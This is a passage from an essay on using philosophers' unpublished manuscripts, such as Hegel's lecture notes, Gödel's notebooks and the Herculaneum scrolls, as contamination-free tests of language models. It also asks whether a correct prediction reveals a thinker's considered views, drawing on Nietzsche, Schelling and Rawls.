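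A good score would be much more informative. If a weak model beat the persistence baseline and the experts on a text it had not seen, that would show that the published works contain enough information for the prediction, and a stronger model should be able to use it too. A given modern model would still need its own test, because its training includes two centuries of commentary that may have changed how it describes Bentham.

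The simplest way to improve these models is to train a copy further on everything the philosopher published. Evans also suggests having a vintage model paraphrase old texts to produce training material for a better vintage model. Since models learn more from varied restatements than from a single original, this might teach the new model much more about Bentham without involving any modern writer. The supply of genuine old text will eventually run out. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, while Evans estimates that a leading model needs perhaps 50 trillion words.

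Evans's other suggestion would give much stronger models, but only with recent cutoffs. A company could train a model on documents in date order, save a copy when it reached the end of, say, 2021, and then continue with the later text. The saved copy would be a vintage model that cost little extra, although Evans warns that training in date order may make both models slightly worse. Comparing the two models would also measure commentary leakage properly, since they would differ mainly in the later text. Any papers that surfaced from 2022 onward would be clean for the saved copy.

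## Which papers have today's models not read?

The strongest current models are trained on data that runs into mid-2026, so a clean test of them needs papers whose contents were not public by then. Many philosophers' papers are still unpublished, but the people who find, catalogue and edit a manuscript usually describe it publicly long before the edition comes out.

### Hegel's lectures in Munich

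The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) published only an outline of much of his system, and scholars know the details mainly from his students' lecture notes. In 2022 Klaus Vieweg of the University of Jena went through five boxes in the library of the archdiocese of Munich and Freising. They contained notes on Hegel's Heidelberg lectures of 1816–18 by one of his first students there, Friedrich Wilhelm Carové. The notes run to some 4,000 pages according to the university's announcement, Hinterberger's *Century discovery on famous philosopher Hegel*, and around 5,000 according to Vieweg in an October 2023 interview, Rigo and Raposo's *Entrevista com Klaus Vieweg sobre os manuscritos dos cadernos de Carové*.

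Librarians had catalogued the boxes, probably between 1947 and 1959. A national online index listed the estate they belonged to, and a scholar pointed out in the 1980s that it still needed to be worked through. Public knowledge of the boxes doesn't weaken the test, because a catalogue entry doesn't reveal a manuscript's argument.

Publicity since 2022 has revealed slightly more about the notes. Enfilade's *Huge New Discovery of Notes on Hegel’s Lectures* (2022), which reprints a newspaper report, quotes Vieweg's early impression that the notes would show how Hegel formed his ideas about art and used Shakespeare's plays to develop them. In the interview, Vieweg listed the courses the notes cover and mentioned that Hegel had meant to write a textbook on psychology. An examiner should drop questions about Shakespeare and the textbook, but would still have thousands of pages to ask about.

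Vieweg's team plans four volumes, and in 2023 expected the work to take three years. No volume seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and Roma Tre University's *Heidelberg 1818* still describes the edition of the 1818 lectures on aesthetics as forthcoming. Those lectures are the most attractive part because no other record of them exists. But according to Vieweg's biography of Hegel, quoted by Rigo and Raposo, Hegel modelled his first Berlin course on aesthetics on his Heidelberg notebook, and students' notes from Berlin are already in print. The persistence baseline could therefore do well, so the examiner should first find out where the Heidelberg and Berlin lectures differ.

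It is also unclear how much of the text is Hegel's. Carové wrote down what Hegel presented, paraphrased his spoken explanations, and later reworked the notes after discussions with Hegel and others. He then gave them to the philosopher Karl Joseph Windischmann, who added comments in the margins. The fairest questions would come from passages that the editors can identify as dictation.

### The sealed scrolls of Herculaneum

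The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD carbonized a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum, and they fall apart when anyone unrolls them. The Vesuvius Challenge, a public effort to read the scrolls while they are still rolled up, scans them with X-rays, uses software to flatten the scanned sheet, and trains machine-learning models to find the ink. On 25 June 2026 it announced in *We read an entire scroll* that its researchers had read one sealed scroll, PHerc. 1667, from end to end.

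The lower part of about 22 columns survives from a treatise on ethics, probably by a Stoic of the second century BC. Nobody knows who wrote it, so it would make a poor test of a model of a particular thinker. The text is also already public, since the group released its transcriptions and scans under an open licence. ESRF, the laboratory that took the X-rays, summarized the text's argument about impulse and practical wisdom in *The day the Herculaneum scrolls began speaking again*. OpenAI's training data for GPT-6 Astra may include text collected up to six weeks later.

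Another scroll in the same announcement, PHerc. 139, is more promising. Researchers read its title, *On Gods*, Book 8, and the name of its author, the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus, but the announcement includes none of its argument. According to the University of Kentucky's *The Day the Herculaneum Scrolls Began Speaking Again*, nobody had previously established that *On Gods* ran to several books. A model could learn a good deal about Philodemus from scrolls that people opened by hand, but this scroll's argument can't be in its training data because nobody has read it.

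For the same reason, nobody can write questions from the text. Scholars would have to guess what Book 8 discusses, and they may have guessed wrong about an earlier scroll. Vesuvius Challenge's *$60,000 First Title Prize Awarded* identifies PHerc. 172 as Philodemus's *On Vices*, apparently Book 1. Scholars had believed that this book was about flattery, but The Past's *Herculaneum Scrolls* notes that the rest of the text identified so far doesn't seem to fit that subject. Forty questions about flattery might have produced no usable answers, and a model trained on the scholars' view would probably have made the same mistake.

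A researcher can download and store an open model today, then write the questions once someone has read the scroll. This is safer than guessing the questions in advance, and nothing published in the meantime can change the stored model's parameters.

### Shorthand and handwriting

Between 1934 and 1955, the logician Kurt Gödel, famous for his incompleteness theorems, filled 15 notebooks with philosophical remarks in Gabelsberger, an old German shorthand. The first volume of a complete edition came out in 2019, and the seventh, *Maximen VII / Maxims VII*, was due out in December 2025. The seven volumes cover eight of the notebooks, so seven notebooks remain.

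The publisher's page for the series, Gödel's *Philosophische Notizbücher / Philosophical Notebooks*, describes each volume. It mentions that the fifth contains a previously unknown, non-mathematical interpretation of the second incompleteness theorem, but doesn't say what the interpretation is. Predicting it would have been an excellent test for a model trained before the volume appeared in 2024.

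Gödel's remaining notebooks are less secret than their publication dates suggest. Several teams have transcribed them in part or in full, according to *Gödel's Documents* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his last decade Gödel also discussed philosophy at length with the logician Hao Wang, who published hundreds of his remarks. An examiner would have to ask each team who holds copies and whether any are online, then check the test questions against Wang's books.

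The shorthand may also make the answer key depend on what its editors expected. Gabelsberger shorthand drops many vowels and word endings. According to University of Helsinki's *Gabelsberger stenography*, even an experienced reader of Gödel's notes must rely on grammar, an understanding of his point and "a clear dose of guesswork". A transcriber who expects Gödel to repeat himself may read an unclear sign as a familiar word, which would make the persistence baseline look better than it should. If a language model helps with the transcription, its predictions could enter the answer key, so a model should never be tested on a text it helped transcribe.

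Husserl used the same shorthand, but his archives have transcribed most of his papers. Visitors can read them at the Husserl Archive Freiburg but cannot order them from home, because Husserl Archive Cologne's *Freiburger Indizes* (2021) states that the archives may not send out originals, copies or transcriptions. Specialists could therefore write questions from transcribed pages that may never have been on the web. However, editors have been publishing Husserl's papers since 1950, and scholars have had decades to quote the unpublished ones, so specialists would need to check each manuscript for commentary.

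Leibniz's papers are much easier to see. Akademienunion's *Leibniz-Edition* estimates that the complete edition has printed around half of them. But Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *The Leibniz Edition's Catalogue* (2022) links to images of every known digitized manuscript, including all of his writings and letters at the library in Hanover. The editors also post drafts of some volumes before printing. A language model probably learns very little from a photograph of Leibniz's handwriting, but any developer could use software to transcribe it, so we can't be sure that today's models haven't read the pages that are online only as images.

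A new translation can make a text look unseen by a model even when the original was already published. In April 2026 Oxford University Press published three volumes of Leibniz's papers from 1677 to 1686. Of the 314 texts, 203 had never appeared in English, but only seven had never appeared in their original language, according to Blog of the APA's *A New Three Volume Edition of Leibniz’s Philosophical Papers (1677–1686)* (2026). A model could have been trained on the rest in Latin, French or German. The same caution applies to Foucault's *The Constitution of a Historical Transcendental in Hegel’s "Phenomenology of Spirit"* (2027), the first English translation of a long-lost thesis from 1949. The publisher's description already links the thesis to specific later concepts.

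### Closed archives and recent deaths

When a library sets a date for opening closed papers, researchers have time to prepare. T. S. Eliot, a poet who had trained as a philosopher, wrote letters to Emily Hale that Princeton kept closed until January 2020, fifty years after her death. Anyone with a suitable model could have recorded its predictions years before they were opened.

Restrictions set by an estate can be less dependable. Martin Heidegger, who died in 1976, wanted his private *Black Notebooks* published only at the end of his collected works. The first volumes appeared in 2014, but the French press had already obtained antisemitic passages from them in December 2013. An examiner who relied on the publication date would have missed this leak.

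For philosophers who died recently, the main danger is that their friends have already read the drafts. Derek Parfit, who died in 2017, circulated his work so widely that a collection of critical essays on his book *On What Matters* came out in 2009, two years before the book. Saul Kripke, who died in 2022, gave lectures in Oxford in 1973, and philosophers passed around a typescript of them until he published them forty years later. Anything either of them left unpublished could have circulated in the same way, even if no library catalogue lists it. The examiner should ask former students and colleagues which drafts they have seen or posted online. The examiner should also approach the executors early, when they can still agree to a test before a librarian publishes a description of the papers.

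### Running the test

Suppose an archive has a transcribed but unpublished notebook. The test could go like this:

1. The archive and the examiner agree in writing who may see the text, when the test will end, and who may publish what. The editors list everything they have already said about the notebook in talks, interviews and grant applications.
2. The examiner fixes the exact version of each model and records its settings. For an open model, this means storing a copy.
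3. Specialists who can see the notebook write the questions and the answer key, and remove anything the public descriptions give away. Nobody else on the project sees the text.
4. The examiner turns off web search and every other tool that could fetch new information, then collects predictions from the models, the baselines and the human experts.
5. The examiner registers the questions, the answer key and the predictions before anyone opens the text to outsiders or starts scoring.
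6. After scoring, the examiner publishes all of it, including the failures.

Registration normally means depositing a dated copy with a public registry, which would reveal the questions. The examiner can instead deposit only a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone later altered a single prediction, the file would produce a different code. Nobody can recover the file from the code, but outsiders could guess a short answer and check whether its code matches, so it is wise to add some random characters to the file before computing the hash.

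Commercial models are harder to test safely because the questions have to pass through the company's servers. The examiner should get a written promise that the company will neither keep the questions nor train on them. Even for someone who hasn't seen the notebook, a four-option question narrows the answer to four possibilities, and several questions about the same topic may narrow it further.

The notebook's pages can stay on the examiner's own computers, because a model can make predictions without them. Scoring written answers requires the real text, so the scorer should be a specialist or an open model running on a computer with no internet connection. Researchers can send published texts to a commercial model for judging, but sending the notebook's pages would disclose the answers.

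Transcriptions at the Husserl archives cannot leave the building, so the examiner could collect the model's predictions elsewhere and have specialists score them in the reading room.

### Why each text works only once

Publishing the results lets the next generation of models learn the text, so each notebook is a clean test for only one generation. The examiner's own article would be the worst commentary leakage, because it would list the answers in the form the test requires.

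Researchers can still test a model on a manuscript published after the model's training ended, as long as someone keeps the model running. Companies retire their old models, but anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model.

Keeping the notebook secret would only postpone this. Chronologic's researchers think it is already too late for a truly sequestered historical test set. An unpublished notebook could be a small exception, but every use would expose the questions to more people and servers. And if developers tried twenty training methods and kept whichever did best on the notebook, the final score would be too high even though no model had been trained on its text.

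Archives that publish in stages can supply a new text for each generation of models. Gödel's remaining notebooks could provide several tests, and Leibniz's papers many more. But some notebooks may be easier to predict than others. If a 2027 model beats the persistence baseline by 10 points on Gödel's ninth notebook and a 2028 model beats it by 15 on the tenth, the newer model may not be better. Running a stored copy of the 2027 model on the tenth notebook would show which model predicts it better.

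### Who decides when a text is opened

The people who can keep a text secret are rarely the people who want to test a model. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton owns the copyright in Gödel's unpublished works. A church library holds the notes on Hegel's lectures, and a team of philosophers is responsible for editing them. Editors usually want to publish first, so they may not mind a short period of secrecy. Funders and other scholars want the text online as soon as possible, and they have the better claim because a philosopher's papers matter more to the people who study them than to the people who test language models.

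Testing a model on unpublished papers usually need not delay their publication, because editing is slow. Vieweg's team had made its first trial transcriptions by October 2023, over three years ago. A two-month test during that time would not have delayed anyone's access to Hegel. Archives should not postpone publication just so that models can be tested on papers they have not read.

The Vesuvius Challenge makes its scans public, so someone outside the project could read the next scroll before the papyrologists do. The Leibniz-Edition also posts provisional versions of some texts. In both cases, the examiner should store the models and collect any predictions early instead of asking the editors to wait.

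An archive could also do harm by giving one AI company exclusive access. That company could train on the pages or publish only its favorable scores. An independent examiner should hold the test and offer it to every developer on the same terms.

### What survives, and who looks for it

The papers available for testing are a biased sample of what philosophers wrote, weighted toward the famous. Carové's notes lay in a catalogued estate for decades until a scholar went through them in case they contained something by Hegel. Notes on a forgotten professor's lectures could also be sitting in an archive, but few people would announce the discovery or pay for an edition.

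It is hard to generalize from a good score on one thinker. A model will have learned from far more writing about Hegel than about his obscure colleagues, so it may predict his views well and theirs badly. Fame also increases leakage, so the cleanest tests will often involve the thinkers models know least about.

Editors tend to publish a thinker's most interesting papers first, and the thinker may have influenced their choice. Gödel drew up lists of what he could publish and of his most important notes. The papers still unpublished after a century of editing can be quite different from the philosophy that made the thinker famous. More than 80 percent of the letters in one recent volume of Leibniz's correspondence, covering May to December 1706, had never been in print, but the editors describe the War of the Spanish Succession as a dominant subject. A model that predicted those letters well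 might be drawing on information about the war rather than his philosophy.

Most ancient philosophy survives because generations of copyists thought it was worth copying. The Herculaneum papyri are a partial exception, because the eruption of Vesuvius preserved whatever was in the library there. But that library held many works by Philodemus, so the sample still reflects somebody's taste. Including some minor philosophers in a set of tests would show how much the models' scores depend on a philosopher's fame.

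## Would a correct prediction show what the thinker would endorse?

Suppose a model beats every baseline at predicting the contents of a notebook that no model has learned about, and the scoring is fair. The model has predicted what the thinker wrote, which is only indirect evidence of what the thinker would have accepted on reflection.

### Why a page may not record a settled view

A thinker might not endorse a manuscript simply because they wrote it when they were young. Mandle (2007) reports in *Pre-Early Rawls* that Gregory, who found Rawls's thesis, remarked that few people would want to answer for their graduate seminar papers, let alone an undergraduate thesis. But early work can show where later ideas came from. An essay in Church Life Journal compares the thesis to Karl Marx's early writings, which revealed the humanist roots of his economic theory. The thesis might explain why Rawls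 distrusted merit and still contain little that the older Rawls would have endorsed.

Abandoned drafts are harder to interpret because writers abandon them for many reasons. Huang (2019), in *Did Nietzsche Want His Notes Burned?*, notes that a writer may have stopped believing the idea, disliked the prose, made the point elsewhere, hoped to find a better argument, or moved on to another project. The draft rarely shows which of these happened.

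In private notes, people copy out opponents' arguments and try out ideas, often without labelling them as such. Parkhurst and Vereb, in *Does Kant have a Nachlass*, quote the Kant scholar Kenneth Westphal, who thinks it is "hazardous" to attribute views to Kant based on his notes because it is unclear whether he endorsed what he wrote in them. Parkhurst and Vereb think the division between published and unpublished work is too crude, and that the weight a document deserves depends on what the investigator is trying to find out.

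A listener's notes add the listener's mistakes, and sometimes malice. When the German philosopher Friedrich Schelling lectured in Berlin in 1841–42, a former friend, the theologian H. E. G. Paulus, obtained a transcript and published it with hostile commentary. Schelling sued and lost, according to *Schelling's Literary Estate* (Angleys, Buchheim and Engel, 2026). Yet he kept a listener's notes on his 1810 Stuttgart lectures so that his sons could use them to decipher his own sketches.

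Editors can change a text even more than listeners do, because they can make a book the author never wrote. The best-known example is Nietzsche's *The Will to Power*.

### How *The Will to Power* became a book

During the 1880s Friedrich Nietzsche planned a book about the will to power, a drive he thought might explain human behavior and perhaps everything in nature. He had not written it when he went mad in January 1889. His sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, took control of his papers. In 1901 his friend Heinrich Köselitz and the brothers Ernst and August Horneffer published a selection of his notes as *The Will to Power*, with 483 numbered sections. Elisabeth and Köselitz expanded it to 1,067 sections in 1906, and this is the version most people mean by the title.

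The editors cut up and joined notes. Huang traces section 417 to a note from the summer of 1883 and part of another from the following winter. Another part of the winter note became section 673. The book also includes notes from 1888, so someone reading it in order moves back and forth across five years of Nietzsche's thinking without warning.

Rottmann, in *Nietzsche erhaschen oder der verbotene Blick in die Werkstatt*, argues that this "edition" was really an interpretation. August Horneffer later suggested printing the manuscripts one after another, without arranging them. This would remove the editor's judgment, but Horneffer saw that it would also be a little unfair to Nietzsche, whose ideas were more developed in his head than on the page. Critics of the modern critical edition have a related complaint, that it turned pages on which Nietzsche wrote in several directions into continuous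 text that looks finished.

To test a model on Nietzsche's views rather than his editors' choices, an examiner should ask about individual notes, using the dates and wording in the notebooks.

### Did Nietzsche reject his notes?

Many scholars think that Nietzsche's published works should take priority over his notes, and some have cited a story about a wastebasket in support. In 1965 the biographer Reginald Hollingdale wrote that when Nietzsche left the Swiss village of Sils-Maria in 1888, he told his landlord to burn some notes, but that the landlord kept them and they ended up in *The Will to Power*. Leiter (2017) concluded in a post, *The Nachlass and "The Will to Power," once again*, that much of the book was work Nietzsche had rejected. Paul Katsafanas, who had called the story a myth, replied under the post that the evidence was weak and concerned only an unspecified part of four months'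 writing.

Huang found better evidence in a 1906 letter from the landlord, who confirmed that Nietzsche had left written sheets in the wastebasket and asked him to burn them. But by Huang's count, only 11 sections of *The Will to Power*, about 1 percent of the book, came from the 13 sheets that Elisabeth recovered from Sils. Those sections are mostly about subjects like morality, and only one touches on the feeling of power. The landlord had given other pages to visitors, so Nietzsche may have discarded somewhat more, but there is no sign that he discarded the whole project.

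Without the wastebasket story, the argument for favoring the published works depends on how Nietzsche wrote. He made his books by selecting material from his notebooks, so, as Leiter points out, he had the chance to publish the rest and didn't. Hollingdale drew from this the strict rule that a note is superfluous if it has a parallel in the books and unacceptable if it doesn't.

If Hollingdale were right, Nietzsche's notes would be nearly useless for testing a model's grasp of his considered views. The only notes that could distinguish a good model from the persistence baseline are those without a parallel in his books, and on Hollingdale's rule those notes record ideas Nietzsche had rejected.

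But Nietzsche didn't work the way this rule assumes. Huang describes a notebook from 1881 that supplied much of *The Gay Science*, published the next year. Nietzsche went back to it for *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) and for a collection of poems in 1888, each time taking notes he had not used before. Someone who read the notebook in 1883 and assumed he had rejected all the notes he hadn't used would have been wrong. Katsafanas also points out that the notebooks contain unpublished material on free will and the criticism of morality, and that nobody takes this to mean Nietzsche had given up those subjects.

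Scholars disagree about what Nietzsche meant to do with his last notes. The editor Mazzino Montinari thought that Nietzsche had already finished everything he wanted to write by the time he collapsed. Thomas Brobjer disagrees, because in December 1888 Nietzsche was still calling *The Antichrist* the first book of a larger work. If Brobjer is right, Nietzsche may have intended some of the late notes for the later books.

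As a compromise, the philosopher Bernard Reginster accepts a note as evidence of Nietzsche's considered view if the published works contain or imply the same view, or if the view could plausibly have developed from them. Huang objects that this still makes the published works the only standard. But the compromise suits a prediction test rather well, because a good model should be able to predict a view that develops from the books without appearing in them, while the persistence baseline cannot.

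### Reasons to trust the private page

Martin Heidegger seems to have held the opposite view from Hollingdale. In his study of Nietzsche, he wrote that what Nietzsche published was always foreground, and that his real philosophy remained in the Nachlass. Huang thinks readers have misunderstood this, and that Heidegger mainly valued the notes of 1887 and 1888 because he believed Nietzsche reached his mature position only then and collapsed before he could publish it. On this reading, the notes deserve trust because they are late, and the fact that they are private is largely incidental.

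Private papers also contain information that books lack. In January 1889, the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey gave a lecture in Berlin calling for archives of writers' manuscripts. As Rottmann explains, Dilthey thought that scholars who have only an author's books must reason in a circle, using the books to reconstruct the author's mind and the mind to explain the books. Scholars can avoid this if they also have drafts and letters.

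Some authors also had reason to hide what they thought. The political philosopher Leo Strauss argued in *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1952) that many earlier philosophers, afraid of persecution, hid their real opinions behind conventional ones and left hints for careful readers. Strauss looked for these hints in published books, but if he was right, unpublished papers may be franker. Bentham's essay on sex between men is a good example. Nietzsche told his friend Franz Overbeck in 1885 that his philosophy could no longer be communicated, "at least not in print", and Reginster thinks he wrote more directly in his notes.

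When an author did hide an opinion, a test on private papers is more valuable than a test on any book. A model that predicted Bentham's essay would have found an opinion that his published works concealed. But anyone can explain away a mismatch by claiming that the author was hiding something, so an examiner should accept that claim only with separate evidence, such as a law against the opinion or a letter admitting to caution. There is such evidence for Bentham, who was writing about a capital crime, but nothing similar stopped Rawls from publishing his undergraduate theology.

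### Schelling grades his own papers

Scholars have to infer what Nietzsche thought of his notes, but Schelling left instructions. He had published little of importance since 1809, and by the 1850s he had decades of unpublished lectures, many in several versions. In February 1853, about a year and a half before he died, he completed an "Overview of What Will Be My Literary Estate" for his sons. The table gives some of his verdicts, as translated by Angleys and colleagues.

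| Manuscript | Schelling's verdict |
|---|---|
| Ten lectures introducing his philosophy of mythology | Ready to print once someone has corrected the errors of dictation |
| *Philosophy of Art* | Print the chapter on tragedy, and at most parts of the others |
| Attempts to derive monotheism | "All very useful, but not for printing" |
| His 1841–42 derivation of three basic principles | Of historical interest, since he had replaced it with a more correct one |
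| Early lectures on the system of philosophy | Use fragments at most, and burn the rest |

These verdicts support Huang's point that rejecting a paper is different from rejecting the ideas in it. Schelling kept the attempts to derive monotheism out of print but thought them useful. He kept the 1841–42 derivation out because he had a better one, and he mentioned being short of time when he wrote it.

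Schelling's sons did not follow all of his instructions. They kept some manuscripts he wanted destroyed, for which scholars are grateful, but they also gave the public a different picture of his final philosophy from the one he intended. In 1842 he had written a new introduction to his lectures on religious revelation, now called the *Berlin Introduction*. He revised it until 1844 without ever being satisfied, and in 1846 he began a different introduction with a different method. By 1853 he thought that, at most, the opening lectures of the old introduction were worth publishing separately. His son Karl, who edited the collected works, revised the old introduction himself and published it alongside the late lectures. Angleys and colleagues argue that Karl did not understand how far his father had moved on from it, and that scholars still mostly read the late Schelling through the *Berlin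 Introduction*.

A model could predict a draft well and still be wrong about what the thinker would endorse. Suppose someone found an unknown Schelling lecture from 1843. A model trained on the usual scholarship might predict it very accurately, because the scholarship describes what Schelling thought in 1843. If we then asked the model for his final position, it would probably describe the system he had abandoned, and its good score on the lecture would make us more likely to believe that answer.

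The translators' account of Schelling's last system is an interpretation that other specialists may dispute, but the verdicts on individual manuscripts are his own. Few philosophers have left anything so useful to an examiner, who could score a model separately on the papers Schelling approved and those he wanted to burn.

### Published papers can be experiments too

Publication may not show what an author believed. Rawls published about forty articles, but according to his editor Samuel Freeman, whom Mandle quotes, he regarded them as "experimental works" for trying out ideas he might later revise or abandon in his books. For years he did not want anyone to collect them. *Historicizing Rawls* describes a similar reluctance to publish his undergraduate lectures, although he left a large archive with occasional notes for future readers.

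Schelling wanted his sons to publish the right manuscripts, while Rawls worried that readers would take his published articles too seriously. An examiner should therefore treat one of Rawls's early articles more like a draft and give more weight to *A Theory of Justice*. If the persistence baseline draws on the articles as well as the books, it may also predict that Rawls held a view he had only been trying out.

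### When a correct prediction misleads

Suppose a notebook yields 100 yes-or-no questions, and its author later changed his mind on 30 of them. One model predicts every answer in the notebook, so it is right about his later views on 70 questions. Another model correctly gives his later view on every question. It scores only 70 on the notebook, so the test ranks it lower, although it is the better guide to what he concluded.

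Similarly, if the test used Rawls's undergraduate thesis, a model that predicted he would accept some form of the social contract would be marked wrong, even though he later defended one in *A Theory of Justice*.

We can work out how much a score on the notebook reveals about the later views. Let s be the number of questions the model gets right on the notebook and d the number on which the author later changed his mind. If s is at least as large as d, then out of 100 questions:

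fewest right about the later views = s − d

most right about the later views = s + d or 200 − s − d, whichever is smaller

The author changed his view on 30 of the 100 questions after writing this notebook, so a model that scores 80 on it could be right about his later views on anywhere from 50 to 90 questions. The number is 50 if all 20 of the model's mistakes are on questions where he kept his view. It is 90 if they are all on questions where he changed it, because a wrong answer about the notebook is then a right answer about the later view. If he had changed his mind on only 5 questions, the range would be 75 to 85.

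Asking more questions would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the notebook rather than from chance. The examiner can narrow it by choosing papers that the author was less likely to have revised.

An examiner could also give the notebook's date and ask what the author thought then, and separately ask what he concluded in the end. A model that predicted only the final view would then get credit for it instead of appearing ignorant. If the two views differ and the model got both right, it would have predicted a change of mind. To score the second answer, the examiner needs a record of the later view that the model did not learn in training.

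### Late, finished and approved

The best evidence of what a thinker would endorse comes from manuscripts they wrote late in life, finished, and meant to publish. Nietzsche's autobiography, *Ecce Homo*, meets all three conditions. He prepared it for publication in 1888, and in December he told Köselitz that he had revised it by weighing each word on a gold scale. Then he collapsed, and his sister locked the manuscript away. Scholars usually count it among his published works, and predicting it would have been about as informative as predicting any book he published himself.

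Such papers are rare. A thinker's last papers are often the least finished, because illness or death interrupted the work. Schelling never completed the introduction he began in 1846, and his son assembled its last lecture from notes on his father's desk. Finished works also tend to come out soon after the author's death, so the training data of today's models usually covers them.

An examiner will usually have to compromise between late passages and finished ones. A rough note from the thinker's last year may better test predictions of his mature views than a polished essay from his youth, provided the note states a position instead of just raising a question. For each question, the examiner should record when the thinker wrote the passage, how finished it was, and any later comments he made on it. If a model does well on passages he kept and badly on those he dropped, it may predict his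 considered views better than its total score suggests.

### Predicting revisions

Even a finished last book shows only what its author had concluded by the time they stopped. Nobody has ever reflected fully on anything, so we can't compare a model's prediction with the views that full reflection would produce. But authors do reconsider what they have written, and sometimes we have the text from before and after. An examiner could show a model the earlier version and ask it to predict what the author changed.

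Rawls revised his best-known idea several times, according to a London Review of Books review of his *Collected Papers*. In 1958 he imagined members of a society discussing their complaints about its institutions. Anyone with a complaint had to propose a principle for judging it and accept that the principle would also apply to future cases, whatever those turned out to be. By 1963 he required principles that everybody could accept, which made the discussion more like a social contract. By 1967 he had added the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society.

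Another revision would make a good multiple-choice question. In a footnote to *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls suggested that any religious doctrine that did not support a right to abortion in the first three months was to that extent unreasonable. The remark enraged several philosophers who opposed abortion. A model could be asked whether he would defend the remark, withdraw it, leave it alone, or qualify it. In 1997 he qualified it, explaining that he had not ruled out a reasonable public argument against such abortions and had only described what would follow if nobody could produce one.

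Current models have surely learned about both of these revisions, so the revisions can only illustrate the method. A clean test needs a later version that the model has not learned about, such as the second of two drafts in an unopened archive. Wittgenstein's many recopied remarks would provide ample material for testing a model with an early enough cutoff. A living philosopher who posts a paper today and revises it next year could provide a test without an archive search.

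The examiner should include passages that the author left unchanged, because otherwise a model could score well by predicting a change every time. The examiner should also test the same model with and without the author's name. Many revisions repair mistakes that any competent philosopher would notice, so predicting them shows skill at philosophy. If the model's predictions improve when it is given the name, it has probably also learned something about how that author thinks.

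Some revisions have little to do with reflection. Authors cut passages to save space, soften them to avoid a quarrel, or change their minds because of events that no one could have predicted by argument. Rawls lost his faith during the Second World War, and late in life he wrote, "I don't profess to understand at all why my beliefs changed." If the author could not explain the change, failing to predict it should hardly count against a model. Letters and prefaces sometimes show why an author revised a passage, and the examiner should give most weight to changes made in response to an argument.

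Predicting many such changes would show that a model could identify which objections a thinker would take seriously and how that thinker would answer them. This is much closer to predicting a considered view than guessing the contents of a notebook is. It still falls short of that, because authors can also revise a good argument into a worse one, or hold on to a mistake until they die.
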